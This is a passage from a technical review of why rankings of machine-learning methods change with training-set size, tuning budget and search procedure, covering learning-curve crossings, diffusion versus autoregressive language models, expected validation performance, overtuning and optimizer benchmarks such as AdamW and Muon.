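They tested the prediction on 15 small public data sets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes usually did better at first, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. In a few cases it never caught up, mostly where there was little data. Viering and Loog count crossings on 7 of the 15 data sets. The experiments used logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty reduces estimation error and often improves logistic regression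 in practice, so it could move the crossing point to a smaller training set or remove naive Bayes's early lead.

### Decision trees and logistic regression

The count of 15 crossings on 36 data sets comes from *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003). A decision tree applies a series of tests to an example, such as whether a customer is over 40, and predicts from the training examples that had the same results. It can use more tests as the data grow, whereas logistic regression always has the same number of weights. In nearly every experiment, the learning curve of logistic regression had levelled off or was about to.

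The data sets came from real applications, each had two classes, and their sizes ranged from about a thousand to two million examples. Training sets started at roughly five examples per logistic-regression parameter and grew as far as the data allowed. The researchers used C4.5, a popular tree program, both alone and in a version that averages ten trees. They gave every method the same training and test examples and repeated the procedure ten times with new samples. They counted two methods as different only if each one's average lay more than one standard deviation from the other's.

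| Result as the training set grew | Data sets |
|---|---|
| Trees overtook logistic regression | 11 |
| Logistic regression overtook trees | 4 |
| Trees led at every size | 9 |
| Logistic regression led at every size | 5 |
| No clear winner at the largest size | 6 |
| Result depended on the performance measure | 1 |

The first two rows give the 15 crossings. Some of them may have begun as ties, because the definition required only that the eventual winner was not ahead at small sizes. There could also be crossings outside the range the study tested. On a data set about patents, trees took the lead only after 100,000 examples, more than most of the other data sets contained.

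The four cases in which logistic regression overtook trees as the training data grew don't fit the explanation that more data favors the more flexible method. Perlich and colleagues found that the noise in the data mattered as well as the amount. To gauge the noise, they measured how well the best method could rank examples of one class above examples of the other. Where this ranking was easy, trees were more accurate at the largest training size on 19 of 21 data sets. Where it was hard and the methods differed at all, logistic regression won on 6 of 10 data sets and tied on 2. Trees search through a huge number of possible questions, so on noisy data they find many patterns that are due only to chance. Three of the four cases in which logistic regression overtook trees were on noisy data.

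The training-set size at which one method overtakes another can depend on the performance measure. On census data used to predict income, trees became more accurate than logistic regression at about 10,000 examples. At 40,000, they were still worse at ranking people by probability of high income, although the curves seemed likely to cross with more data. Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold an example falls, while ranking also needs good probabilities, which trees take more data to learn.

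To show how much data size could affect a published comparison, the researchers picked the training-set size on each data set that most favoured trees. Trees then had 22 wins, 13 ties and 1 loss in accuracy against logistic regression. With sizes picked to favour logistic regression, trees had 8 wins, 14 ties and 14 losses. An honest author could get either kind of result, depending on how much data was available. A large comparison in 2000 had found that logistic regression made 7% fewer errors on average than C4.5, a tree method, but its training sets averaged 900 examples. The largest training sets in the 2003 study averaged 60,000.

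The researchers ran C4.5 with its default settings, so better tuning might have helped it on noisy data. They varied one important setting on one large, noisy data set and found no reason to change their conclusions. They also tried several variants of logistic regression that select features or penalize large weights. Some helped on small training sets but did not change which kind of method performed better.

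They also combined the two methods on a housing data set by giving the tree the logistic-regression prediction as an extra input. The hybrid did about as well as the better method at each end of the range of training-set sizes, and clearly better than both near the size where their ranking reversed.

### How often do learning curves cross?

Other studies found few crossings. In 1996, Ron Kohavi compared naive Bayes with C4.5 on nine data sets, and on eight of them the same method performed better at every training-set size. He concluded that most of the learning curves would not cross even with much more data. Viering and Loog note that the data sets may have been too small to reveal a crossing, and the patent example shows that curves can cross at large training-set sizes.

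Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, varied the amount of training data for neural networks over several orders of magnitude. They found that small subsets could give more reliable choices between models than the full data, with less computation. The tree experiments suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that the models compared were all large neural networks, and so more alike than a tree and a linear classifier. Viering and Loog describe a study by Hestness and colleagues in which loss fell roughly as c/d^β, where d is the training-set size. β depended mostly on the task, while the network design mostly changed c. Two such curves with the same β never cross, because one is always a fixed multiple of the other.

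Researchers may therefore learn a lot from a small sample when comparing similar networks, but they should expect the ranking of a linear and a non-linear method to depend on data size. In a study of 294 data sets, also described by Viering and Loog, Strang and colleagues found that non-linear methods tended to outperform linear ones on larger data sets.

*LCDB 1.0* collected learning curves for 20 classifiers on 246 data sets and concluded that the large majority were well behaved, meaning that error kept falling as data grew and each additional example helped less than the one before. A survey from the same year, *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022), also called badly behaved curves an exception.

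*LCDB 1.1*, the 2025 database, covers 28 learners and 265 data sets. Each training size is only about 9% larger than the last, compared with 41% in the older one. With 25 repetitions at each size and a correction for the many points compared, about 14% of the curves broke at least one of the two rules. The same tests flagged about 8% of the older curves. The rate differed greatly between methods: 1.5% for decision trees, 5.3% for logistic regression, 38% for linear discriminant analysis (a classifier based on class averages and correlations) and 58% for one type of support vector machine.

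These percentages describe the shapes of single curves, not how often pairs of curves cross. Well-behaved curves can cross, as those of methods A and B above do, and a badly behaved curve may not cross any other. But bad behaviour allows reversals that the two-part formula leaves out. Loog and Viering (2022) explain the two main kinds of bad behaviour in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*.

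Peaking means that error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as training examples are added. In linear discriminant analysis, the peak comes when there are about as many examples as features. The method divides by estimates of how much the data vary in each direction. Around that point, many of these estimates are inaccurate and close to zero, so dividing by them turns small mistakes into large ones. Suppose its error is 0.30 with 50 examples, 0.45 with 100 and 0.15 with 1,000, while a steadier method's error is 0.35, 0.32 and 0.20. Linear discriminant analysis then leads, falls behind and leads again.

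Dipping means that error rises as training data are added and never recovers, even with unlimited data. It can happen when no model the method can produce is correct and training minimizes something other than the error used for testing. For example, many classifiers minimize a smooth penalty because the number of misclassified examples is hard to minimize directly. With more data, such a method gets better at its training objective but may get worse on the test. It can then fall behind another method that it used to beat, even if that method has stopped improving.

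Some odd learning curves come from the software. In *LCDB 1.1*, the curves for small neural networks had peaks at the same few training sizes on many data sets. The program trained on batches of examples, and at those sizes the last batch contained only one or a few examples, which disturbed training. Rescaling the input features removed these peaks. All methods ran with default hyperparameters, so tuning might remove other irregularities.

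Crossings also made successive halving less reliable in this study. This automatic selection procedure tests all candidates on a little data, drops the worst and tests the rest on more data. On five methods whose learning curves often crossed, a search that began with 16 examples missed both the best and the second-best method about 80% of the time. Starting with 59 examples helped considerably, which suggests that many of the crossings occurred at very small training-set sizes.

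The final release also covers newer methods for tabular data, including CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the neural networks TabNet, RealMLP and TabPFN. With these included, *Learning Curves Database 1.1* reports bad behaviour in about 15% of curves, so the problem is not limited to older classifiers.

### Training on the same text many times

Developers of language models may run short of new high-quality text, so researchers also study models trained repeatedly on the same text. The amount of distinct text and the amount of training can then vary separately, and changing either can reverse a ranking.

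Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. Masked diffusion models instead hide a random share of the tokens and predict them from the visible ones on both sides. In earlier comparisons, where models were trained on each token only once, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much computation as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether diffusion models needed more computation or more distinct text. To separate the two, they trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens for up to 800 passes.

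With 100 million tokens, the validation losses were:

| Training | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best result with repeated passes | 3.71 | 3.55 |

Guessing at random among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8 nats, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing after one pass. The autoregressive models did best at 50 passes and then began to overfit, predicting new text worse as they fitted the training text more closely. The best diffusion result came at 500 passes, with no sign of overfitting.

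To measure the value of repetition, Prabhudesai and colleagues used a formula from earlier work. If a model makes p passes through U distinct tokens, the training is worth as much as one pass through

U · (1 + R · (1 − e^(−(p − 1)/R)))

fresh tokens. A larger R means that repeated text keeps its value longer. They estimated R at about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion. After 100 passes through 100 million tokens, the training would then be worth about 3.1 billion fresh tokens to an autoregressive model and 9.1 billion to a diffusion model. The autoregressive figure is less reliable, because in this formula extra passes can lose their value but never do harm, and these models did get worse with too many.

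The computation diffusion needs to take the lead grew roughly as U^2.17, where U is the amount of distinct text. Ten times as much distinct text therefore multiplies the threshold by about 150. With a fixed computing budget, diffusion can win when text is scarce and lose once enough new text is available. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that more or better data delayed the crossing and that larger models brought it forward. In its largest reported case, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook a matched autoregressive model on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code.

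Researchers disagree about why diffusion benefits more from repetition. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the difference to random masking, which makes each pass over the data a somewhat different task. When they trained autoregressive models on text in 16 different token orders instead of one, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion. Hiding some input tokens or randomly switching off some connections between tokens did not help. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap with diffusion.

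*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes most of the benefit to randomly removing tokens, not to the diffusion objective. In its experiments, autoregressive models matched or beat diffusion models when trained with suitable regularization, which limits overfitting. The regularization techniques included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small.

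Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for both kinds of model. They took them from earlier work on autoregressive models and suggest that this may have slightly favoured those models. But every model had the same weight decay, and the autoregressive models lost because they overfitted, which stronger weight decay might have reduced. The measured crossing is therefore good evidence about models trained with those settings. It is uncertain whether the crossing would still appear if regularization were tuned separately for each kind of model, at each amount of text and number of passes.

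## How much of a measured gap comes from tuning effort?

The diffusion and autoregressive models in the last comparison shared one set of hyperparameters, so part of the gap between them may exist because those settings suited one kind of model better. Many published comparisons have the same problem. Tuning usually helps, but some methods much more than others, so the size of a gap, and sometimes which method wins, depends on how many configurations the researcher tried.

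### The best of k tries

Suppose a researcher tries random configurations of two methods and keeps the best one for each. A's configurations give accuracies spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.80, and B's between 0.60 and 0.85. On average, k random points divide a range into k + 1 equal gaps, and the highest point lies one gap below the top. The expected best of k trials is therefore

minimum + range × k/(k + 1).

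| Trials per method | A | B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.725 | A |
| 2 | 0.767 | 0.767 | tie |
| 9 | 0.790 | 0.825 | B |
| 50 | 0.798 | 0.845 | B |

B's range is 2.5 times as wide as A's, so each extra trial adds 2.5 times as much to B's expected best result as to A's. On average, A is the better choice for someone who will try one configuration, and B for someone who will try nine. But B still wins 40% of the time with one trial each, and A still wins about 9% of the time with nine trials each.

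Unequal tuning budgets can reverse a ranking. If a researcher gives nine trials to their own method, A, and two to an older method, B, then A wins 0.790 to 0.767. With nine trials each, B would win by 0.035.

In practice, a method's scores are rarely spread evenly across its configurations. If only 5% of them work well, a random search needs 14 trials for a 50% chance of finding one and 45 for a 90% chance. Such a method is likely to look poor in a small search, however good its best configurations are.

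### Estimating the curve from one search

Measuring the expected best of k trials directly would mean repeating the whole search many times for every k. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that a single random search is enough. If one trial scores at most v with probability F(v), then n independent trials all score at most v with probability F(v)^n. Suppose the search consists of N trials, with scores sorted from v_1 (the lowest) to v_N (the highest). The fraction of trials that score at most v_i is i/N, which serves as the estimate of F(v_i). The estimated expected best of n trials is then

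E_n = Σ v_i · [(i/N)^n − ((i − 1)/N)^n],

where the sum runs over all N scores and the bracket is the estimated probability that v_i is the best of n. With four trials scoring 0.60, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80, the weights for n = 2 are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives 0.756.

They call this quantity expected validation performance and recommend plotting it for every n up to N. The plot needs no extra training runs, but it does require random search, because a tuner that chooses each configuration based on earlier results breaks the assumption of independence. The plot also doesn't estimate performance for budgets larger than N.

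The horizontal axis can show tuning time instead of the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues tuned a sentiment classifier with three ways of turning words into numbers. GloVe gives each word one fixed list of numbers, while ELMo uses a pretrained network whose output also depends on the surrounding words. Researchers can freeze this network or fine-tune it along with the classifier. GloVe did best with less than two hours of tuning, frozen ELMo with between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo with a much larger budget, such as ten days. An earlier study had concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it, but in this set-up that was true only for the middle range of tuning budgets.

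*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this formula's estimate is too low on average for any n above one. The formula in effect draws n scores from the N with replacement, so it sometimes draws the same trial twice, and the duplicate adds nothing. Averaging the best score over all sets of n different trials removes the bias. In the example above, the average best score over the six pairs of trials is 0.770, while the formula gives 0.756.

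The bias can change which method appears better. Tang and colleagues simulated searches based on real results for two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler network, the multilayer perceptron. The LSTM was harder to tune but better after some effort. With searches of 25 trials, the biased formula on average put the perceptron ahead at budgets of 20 to 25, where the LSTM was actually better. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to compute confidence intervals by resampling the observed scores. At a budget of 20, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) replaces these intervals with bands that contain the entire tuning curve with the stated probability, whatever the distribution of scores. It also recommends plotting the median best score instead of the mean.

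### Older methods that caught up

Researchers tend to tune their own method while developing it and to take competing methods' results from earlier papers. A tuning curve can reveal this difference in effort afterwards. Dodge and colleagues retuned four models from a paper that introduced a test of whether one sentence implies another. They counted how many random trials each model needed, on average, to match its published score. The simplest baseline needed 2 trials, and the paper's proposed model needed 20. With large budgets, all four models scored substantially higher than published. The best model changed with the budget, although the neural models' scores were close to one another.

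The best-known case concerns language models. By 2017, papers had reported lower perplexities for several new recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update an internal state, than for the LSTM. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM with two of them, the recurrent highway network and a design found by automated architecture search, at equal numbers of parameters. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay, several dropout rates and the share of parameters given to word embeddings, using about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

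These are test perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, for models with 24 to 28 million parameters:

| Model | Published earlier | After thorough tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained models with different seeds and decided to treat differences of more than 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead of 1.4 over the automated design is small but probably real. Retuning improved the highway network much less than it improved the LSTM. The team thinks this is most likely because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than earlier researchers had tuned the LSTM. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured LSTMs, and some of the improvement came from changes to how they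 built the models rather than from hyperparameters.

Reusing settings tuned on another dataset could also have moved the LSTM from first place to last. A one-layer LSTM tuned on WikiText-2 reached a perplexity of 65.9, while the other two architectures, also tuned on WikiText-2, reached 75.6 and 69.8. With settings tuned for the Penn Treebank, a corpus about half the size, the same LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2.

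*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and another to tell them apart from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants with different loss functions, and it was unclear which was best. The study gave seven variants very similar networks and tried 100 random configurations of each on four image collections. It measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images (lower is better).

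Most GAN variants reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a weaker variant with many trials could beat a stronger one with few. With few trials, the scores varied too much for a statistically significant comparison. Lucic and colleagues concluded that no variant consistently beat the non-saturating GAN from the original 2014 paper.

The results in their table are less even than that conclusion suggests. The Wasserstein GAN, a 2017 variant, had a slightly better average than the non-saturating GAN on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8), a clearly better one on faces (41.3 against 55.0), and was also ahead on the other two collections. However, it was harder to tune on new data. When the researchers chose narrow hyperparameter ranges on one collection and used them on the others, they worked well for the non-saturating GAN but less reliably for the Wasserstein GAN. The choice between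 the two therefore depends on how much tuning a user can do on each new collection.

### A test with up to 200 trials per method

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* tuned ten algorithms for offline policy learning, in which a program learns to control a robot or play a game from recordings of someone or something else doing it, without practising. The study used 114 datasets, half from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks such as moving a simulated robot. Five of the algorithms ran only on the continuous-control tasks. Each algorithm got up to 200 hyperparameter trials on each dataset it ran on, for a total of 162,864 trained policies (programs that choose actions) and nearly a million GPU-hours.

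The researchers first compared their tuned models with reference runs that used the original code and the published or recommended settings. On the 49 datasets that both sets of runs covered, tuning changed the order of the algorithms. BCQ and IQL both limit the harm from actions that the recordings do not cover. IQL was behind BCQ in the reference runs but ahead of it after tuning, both on the average of the middle half of the scores and on the average shortfall from the performance in the recordings. The tuned runs mostly used a common code library, so differences in code may also have contributed to the change.

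In the tuning-budget experiment discussed earlier, scores on continuous tasks mostly levelled off within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle. On the Atari games, the ranking came close to its final order within 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising. Scores and rankings can settle at different times because a ranking depends only on the differences between methods' scores. If the leading methods are nearly tied, small late gains can reorder them, but if they are far apart, even large gains may not. The experiment measured agreement with the ranking at 200 trials, which is perfect at 200 trials by definition, so it cannot show whether the order would have kept changing after that.

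As mentioned earlier, scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of cases. Within the best quarter of configurations, though, the two kinds of variation were about equal, as Bouthillier and colleagues also found for the winners of thorough searches. Running extra seeds measures how much one configuration's result varies, but it cannot make up for a search that never found a good configuration.

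After tuning, ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, did best overall on the continuous tasks. One of the simplest methods, which just imitates the best recorded games, did best on Atari. Another algorithm, CQL, came last on the continuous tasks and third on Atari.

The choice of datasets could change the winner even with full tuning. The researchers drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes and checked how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summary measures.

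| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate was about 10%. Published evaluations in this field are often no larger than the smaller subsets. One well-known paper used 12 combinations of task and dataset for its continuous-control results. The researchers also searched the random subsets and found, for each of ACT, BCQ and a third algorithm, Decision Transformer, a set of 10 to 12 datasets on which it clearly ranked first. An author could therefore make a preferred algorithm win by choosing datasets selectively, without weakening any competitor's tuning.

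### Fitting the validation data

Too much tuning can also cause problems, because validation scores are partly luck and a search that keeps the highest score favours lucky configurations. Suppose 50 configurations all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and each is scored on its own random sample of 1,000 validation examples. The standard error is about 0.013, and the best of the 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors too high, at roughly 0.83. The inflation is smaller if all configurations share one validation set, as they normally do, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together instead of favouring one configuration.

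An inflated score need not mean a bad choice, since every choice in this example is equally good. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) therefore separate the two problems in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They call the configuration with the best validation score so far the incumbent. Overtuning is the true error of the final incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent during the search. Relative overtuning is this difference divided by the largest improvement in true error over the first configuration. If the first configuration has a true error of 0.20, a later incumbent 0.16 and the final one 0.17, the search has lost 0.01 of a possible gain of 0.04, so relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first.

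Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the tuning records of seven published studies, leaving out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning hardly improved the test score at any stage. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a worse test score than they started with. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in others it affected more than half of the searches.

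One of the studies systematically varied the method, data size and validation procedure, with budgets of up to 500 trials. The risk of overtuning rose as the search went on, but then levelled off. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost as for a penalized linear model, and about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which uses different parts of the data in turn as the validation set, cut the odds by almost 40% compared with a single split. A long search on little data can therefore hurt flexible methods more than simple ones, even if every method gets the same budget.

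Rankings of similar methods seem more stable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* tested the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test score, which is normally against the rules. It trained eight neural networks on each of five tasks, with 30 random configurations in each of 30 repetitions. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on one image task and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. When all the networks got this advantage, the winner stayed the same on all five tasks, and only two pairs of nearly tied neighbours swapped places. When only one network at a time got it, 18 of the 40 networks moved up the ranking. The experiment used only random search, and a tuner that learns from earlier scores might exploit the test set more.

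Users of large language models face the same problem when they tune prompts, the instructions and examples they give a finished model. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. They call the inflated score of the best prompt the winner's curse. They argue that researchers should evaluate the whole tuning procedure by estimating the expected performance, on new questions, of whatever prompt a search with a given budget returns. This matches the definition of L(A; d, m, b), which includes the tuning budget b.

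The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. That reference is an average over all shortlisted prompts, with only slightly more weight on the better ones. For example, a prompt that scores 0.30 gets about 5% more weight than one that scores 0.25. Part of the difference is therefore a real advantage of the best prompt over the average one. The paper also reports a more direct check, in which the best prompt was chosen on some of the questions and scored on the rest, over repeated splits. Those scores were on average 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it.

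Inflation of that size matters when gains are small. In one of the mathematics searches, the model GLM-4 scored 0.255 with its default prompt and 0.257 with the best tuned prompt, so tuning seemed to help slightly. But on held-out questions, the tuned prompts averaged 0.248.

### What should equal tuning mean?

Giving each method the same number of trials is the simplest rule and the easiest to check, but it ignores how long a trial takes. When Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a convolutional network, the network took the lead after about 10 trials each. But one trial took 39 seconds for the network on a GPU and 1.6 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU. All 50 trials of logistic regression took less than 80 seconds and found a configuration with 39.8% accuracy. The network needed 16 trials, or about ten minutes, to reach an expected accuracy of 39.5%. Logistic regression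 therefore stays ahead much longer if the methods are given equal time instead of equal numbers of trials.

Comparing methods at equal computing time rewards efficient code and suitable hardware as well as good methods. The time budget set for a system also may not match the time it uses. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison in which three systems that choose and tune models automatically were given the same time budget, but only two enforced it as a strict limit. The third, the researchers' own, used it only to control a loop. The paper recommends reporting the time each system actually used.

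The search procedure can also reverse a ranking. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared search methods on 16 hyperparameter-tuning problems. Of three standard search methods, a greedy one, which always tries the configuration that currently looks best, ranked first with 20 trials and last with 100. Another, which gives extra weight to uncertain configurations, went from last to first. Tuning every learning method with the same search method and number of trials can therefore still favour whichever learning method that search suits at that budget.

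The hardest thing to equalize is the quality of the search space, meaning the ranges of settings that trials are drawn from. In the example with methods A and B, suppose years of experience have taught researchers to try only settings that score in the upper half of B's accuracy range, from 0.725 to 0.85. B's expected accuracy after one trial is then 0.788 instead of 0.725, and B leads A at every budget. No trial count includes the earlier work that narrowed the search. Dodge and colleagues doubt that researchers can measure such experience and conclude there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

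A search range is probably too narrow if the best configurations cluster at its edge. JumpStart checked for this in nine of its ten algorithms by comparing the best 10% of trials with all trials, and found little difference for most of them. The most influential hyperparameter varied between algorithms. On continuous tasks, it was the learning rate for ACT, the weight given to future rewards for BCQ and the network's width for Decision Transformer. Tuning only the learning rate would therefore favour ACT over the other two, even with the same number of trials for each. Changing the search space after seeing results can also bias a comparison. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), an optimizer benchmark with 23 candidate configurations per case, reports that earlier results guided additions to its pool and that other ranges could change which option seems easiest to tune.

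One could also compare methods at their default settings. This suits the many users who will never run a search, and it treats good defaults as part of a good method. Lucic and colleagues make a related argument that random search favors methods with fewer hyperparameters, but that this is fair because users who tune the methods get the same advantage. Defaults can also be improved. JumpStart built new ones for six algorithms by taking the median of each setting among the best configurations on other tasks. On 25 tasks not used to build them, these defaults raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 0.47 to 0.70 with no search on the new task. Full tuning reached 0.93, so the new defaults achieved about half of its gain.

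Default settings reflect the conditions under which someone chose them. An old method's defaults may come from years of use on popular datasets, and a new method's from a few weeks of work. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studied direct preference optimization, which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. It found that good settings transferred unreliably between model sizes and model families. A ranking at default settings is useful to someone who will use those defaults under similar conditions, but it is weak evidence about which method is better after tuning.

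Whichever rule researchers choose, readers need to know how they tuned their methods, and papers often leave this out. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. They found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

When the tuning budgets are known but unequal, the comparison can still support a conclusion if the method with the smaller budget wins. If a new model with 100 trials beats an LSTM with 1,500, the LSTM's extra tuning cannot explain the result. If the new model loses, it may be worse, or it may only have needed more trials.

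## Why did the gains claimed for new optimizers shrink when everything was tuned?

Unequal tuning has distorted optimizer research for years. Several recent papers reported that a new optimizer trained language models twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. When other researchers tuned AdamW as carefully as its rivals, they measured speedups of at most about 1.4 times. The size of the speedup and which rival was fastest depended on model size, training length and batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update).

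### What an optimizer does

Each training step calculates the gradient on a batch of examples. The gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased. The optimizer turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the parameters. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients, which reduces the noise between batches.

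AdamW also keeps a running average v of each parameter's squared gradient. If m is the running average of the gradient, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay, AdamW changes a parameter w as follows:

w ← w − η · m/(√v + ε) − η · λ · w.

Dividing by √v makes the steps about the same size for parameters with small and large gradients. The constant ε, usually 0.00000001, prevents division by zero. The last term shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

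AdamW treats every parameter separately, although most parameters of a transformer belong to matrices. Muon works on a whole matrix at a time. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and Muon sets all the factors of the momentum matrix to about 1 before using it as the update. The weights then change as much in directions where the gradient is weak as in those where it is strong. Soap uses correlations in past gradients to rotate a matrix's gradient into new coordinates, then runs Adam, AdamW's predecessor, in those coordinates. It builds on Shampoo, an older optimizer that multiplies the gradient by matrices computed from the same correlations. Researchers call Muon, Soap and Shampoo matrix-based optimizers and AdamW a scalar-based one.

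### Optimizers that contain other optimizers

With certain settings, some optimizers behave like others. Momentum becomes SGD when its momentum coefficient is zero, and Adam behaves like momentum when ε is very large. Adam divides each parameter's update by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. If √v is between 0 and 1 for every parameter and ε is 1,000, the divisor is always between 1,000 and 1,001. Adam then no longer adapts to each parameter, and a learning rate 1,000 times as high restores the size of the steps.

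Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, concluded that a fully tuned optimizer should never do worse than one it contains as a special case. Earlier results had seemed to contradict this. Wilson and colleagues (2017) found that Adam had worse validation accuracy than SGD on every task, but they had tuned only the learning rate and its decay schedule. Choi and colleagues reproduced one of these results on an image task. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. On another image task, Adam did worse than momentum when they tuned only the learning rate, but did better when they tuned everything. The best ε varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, so leaving it at its default can put Adam at a large disadvantage.

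Their argument doesn't apply to pairs such as AdamW and Muon, where neither optimizer is a special case of the other. It also assumes unlimited tuning. In their experiments, fewer than 20 trials often gave results close to those of the full search, but only after preliminary experiments had shown which ranges to search.

In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) compared optimizers from the point of view of a user without such experience. They tested 15 popular optimizers on eight tasks, with four learning-rate schedules, and tried 1, 25, 50 or 75 configurations when tuning. After more than 50,000 runs, they found no clear winner. Adam remained among the strongest, and trying several optimizers at their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one.

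None of their tasks used a transformer, so they may have missed real differences between optimizers. In the study by Choi and colleagues, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target loss on the one transformer, but all the optimizers did about equally well on one of the image tasks.

### Ten rivals against a tuned AdamW

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first published in 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues ran the most thorough test on language models so far. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on transformers of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Most runs used 1 to 8 times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, and a few used 16 times. They compared the models by their final loss on held-out web text.

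Many papers had compared new optimizers with an AdamW baseline that used settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for small models. On a model with about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that was 1.2 times as fast as tuned AdamW would therefore have looked up to 2.4 times as fast as the baseline. In a fully tuned run with 130 million parameters, the best learning rate for AdamW was 0.008, about 13 times the value in the recipe.

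Giving all optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron (another matrix-based optimizer) and 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. Kron and Lion would both look worse than they are at AdamW's weight decay.

A full search over every combination of settings would have cost too much, so the team tuned in three phases.

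1. In six settings (all three models up to 520 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, and the smallest also at 2, 4 and 8 times that ratio), they varied one hyperparameter at a time over a list of values. They kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no single change helped.
2. They then looked for hyperparameters whose best value depended on model size or training length. A hyperparameter counted as stable if one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in all six settings. AdamW had four unstable ones: learning rate, weight decay, batch size and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak. Muon had only one, the learning rate. The team retuned the unstable ones in six further settings.
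3. To get settings for the largest model, they fitted a formula to the best values found so far, with model size and number of training tokens as inputs, and extrapolated.

This procedure can miss improvements that require changing two hyperparameters together. To check the extrapolation, the team ran a complete search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They report no such search for Muon at that size, which matters for a later dispute.

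They measured speed-up in training tokens. For each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of tokens D,

L(D) = a · D^(−b) + c,

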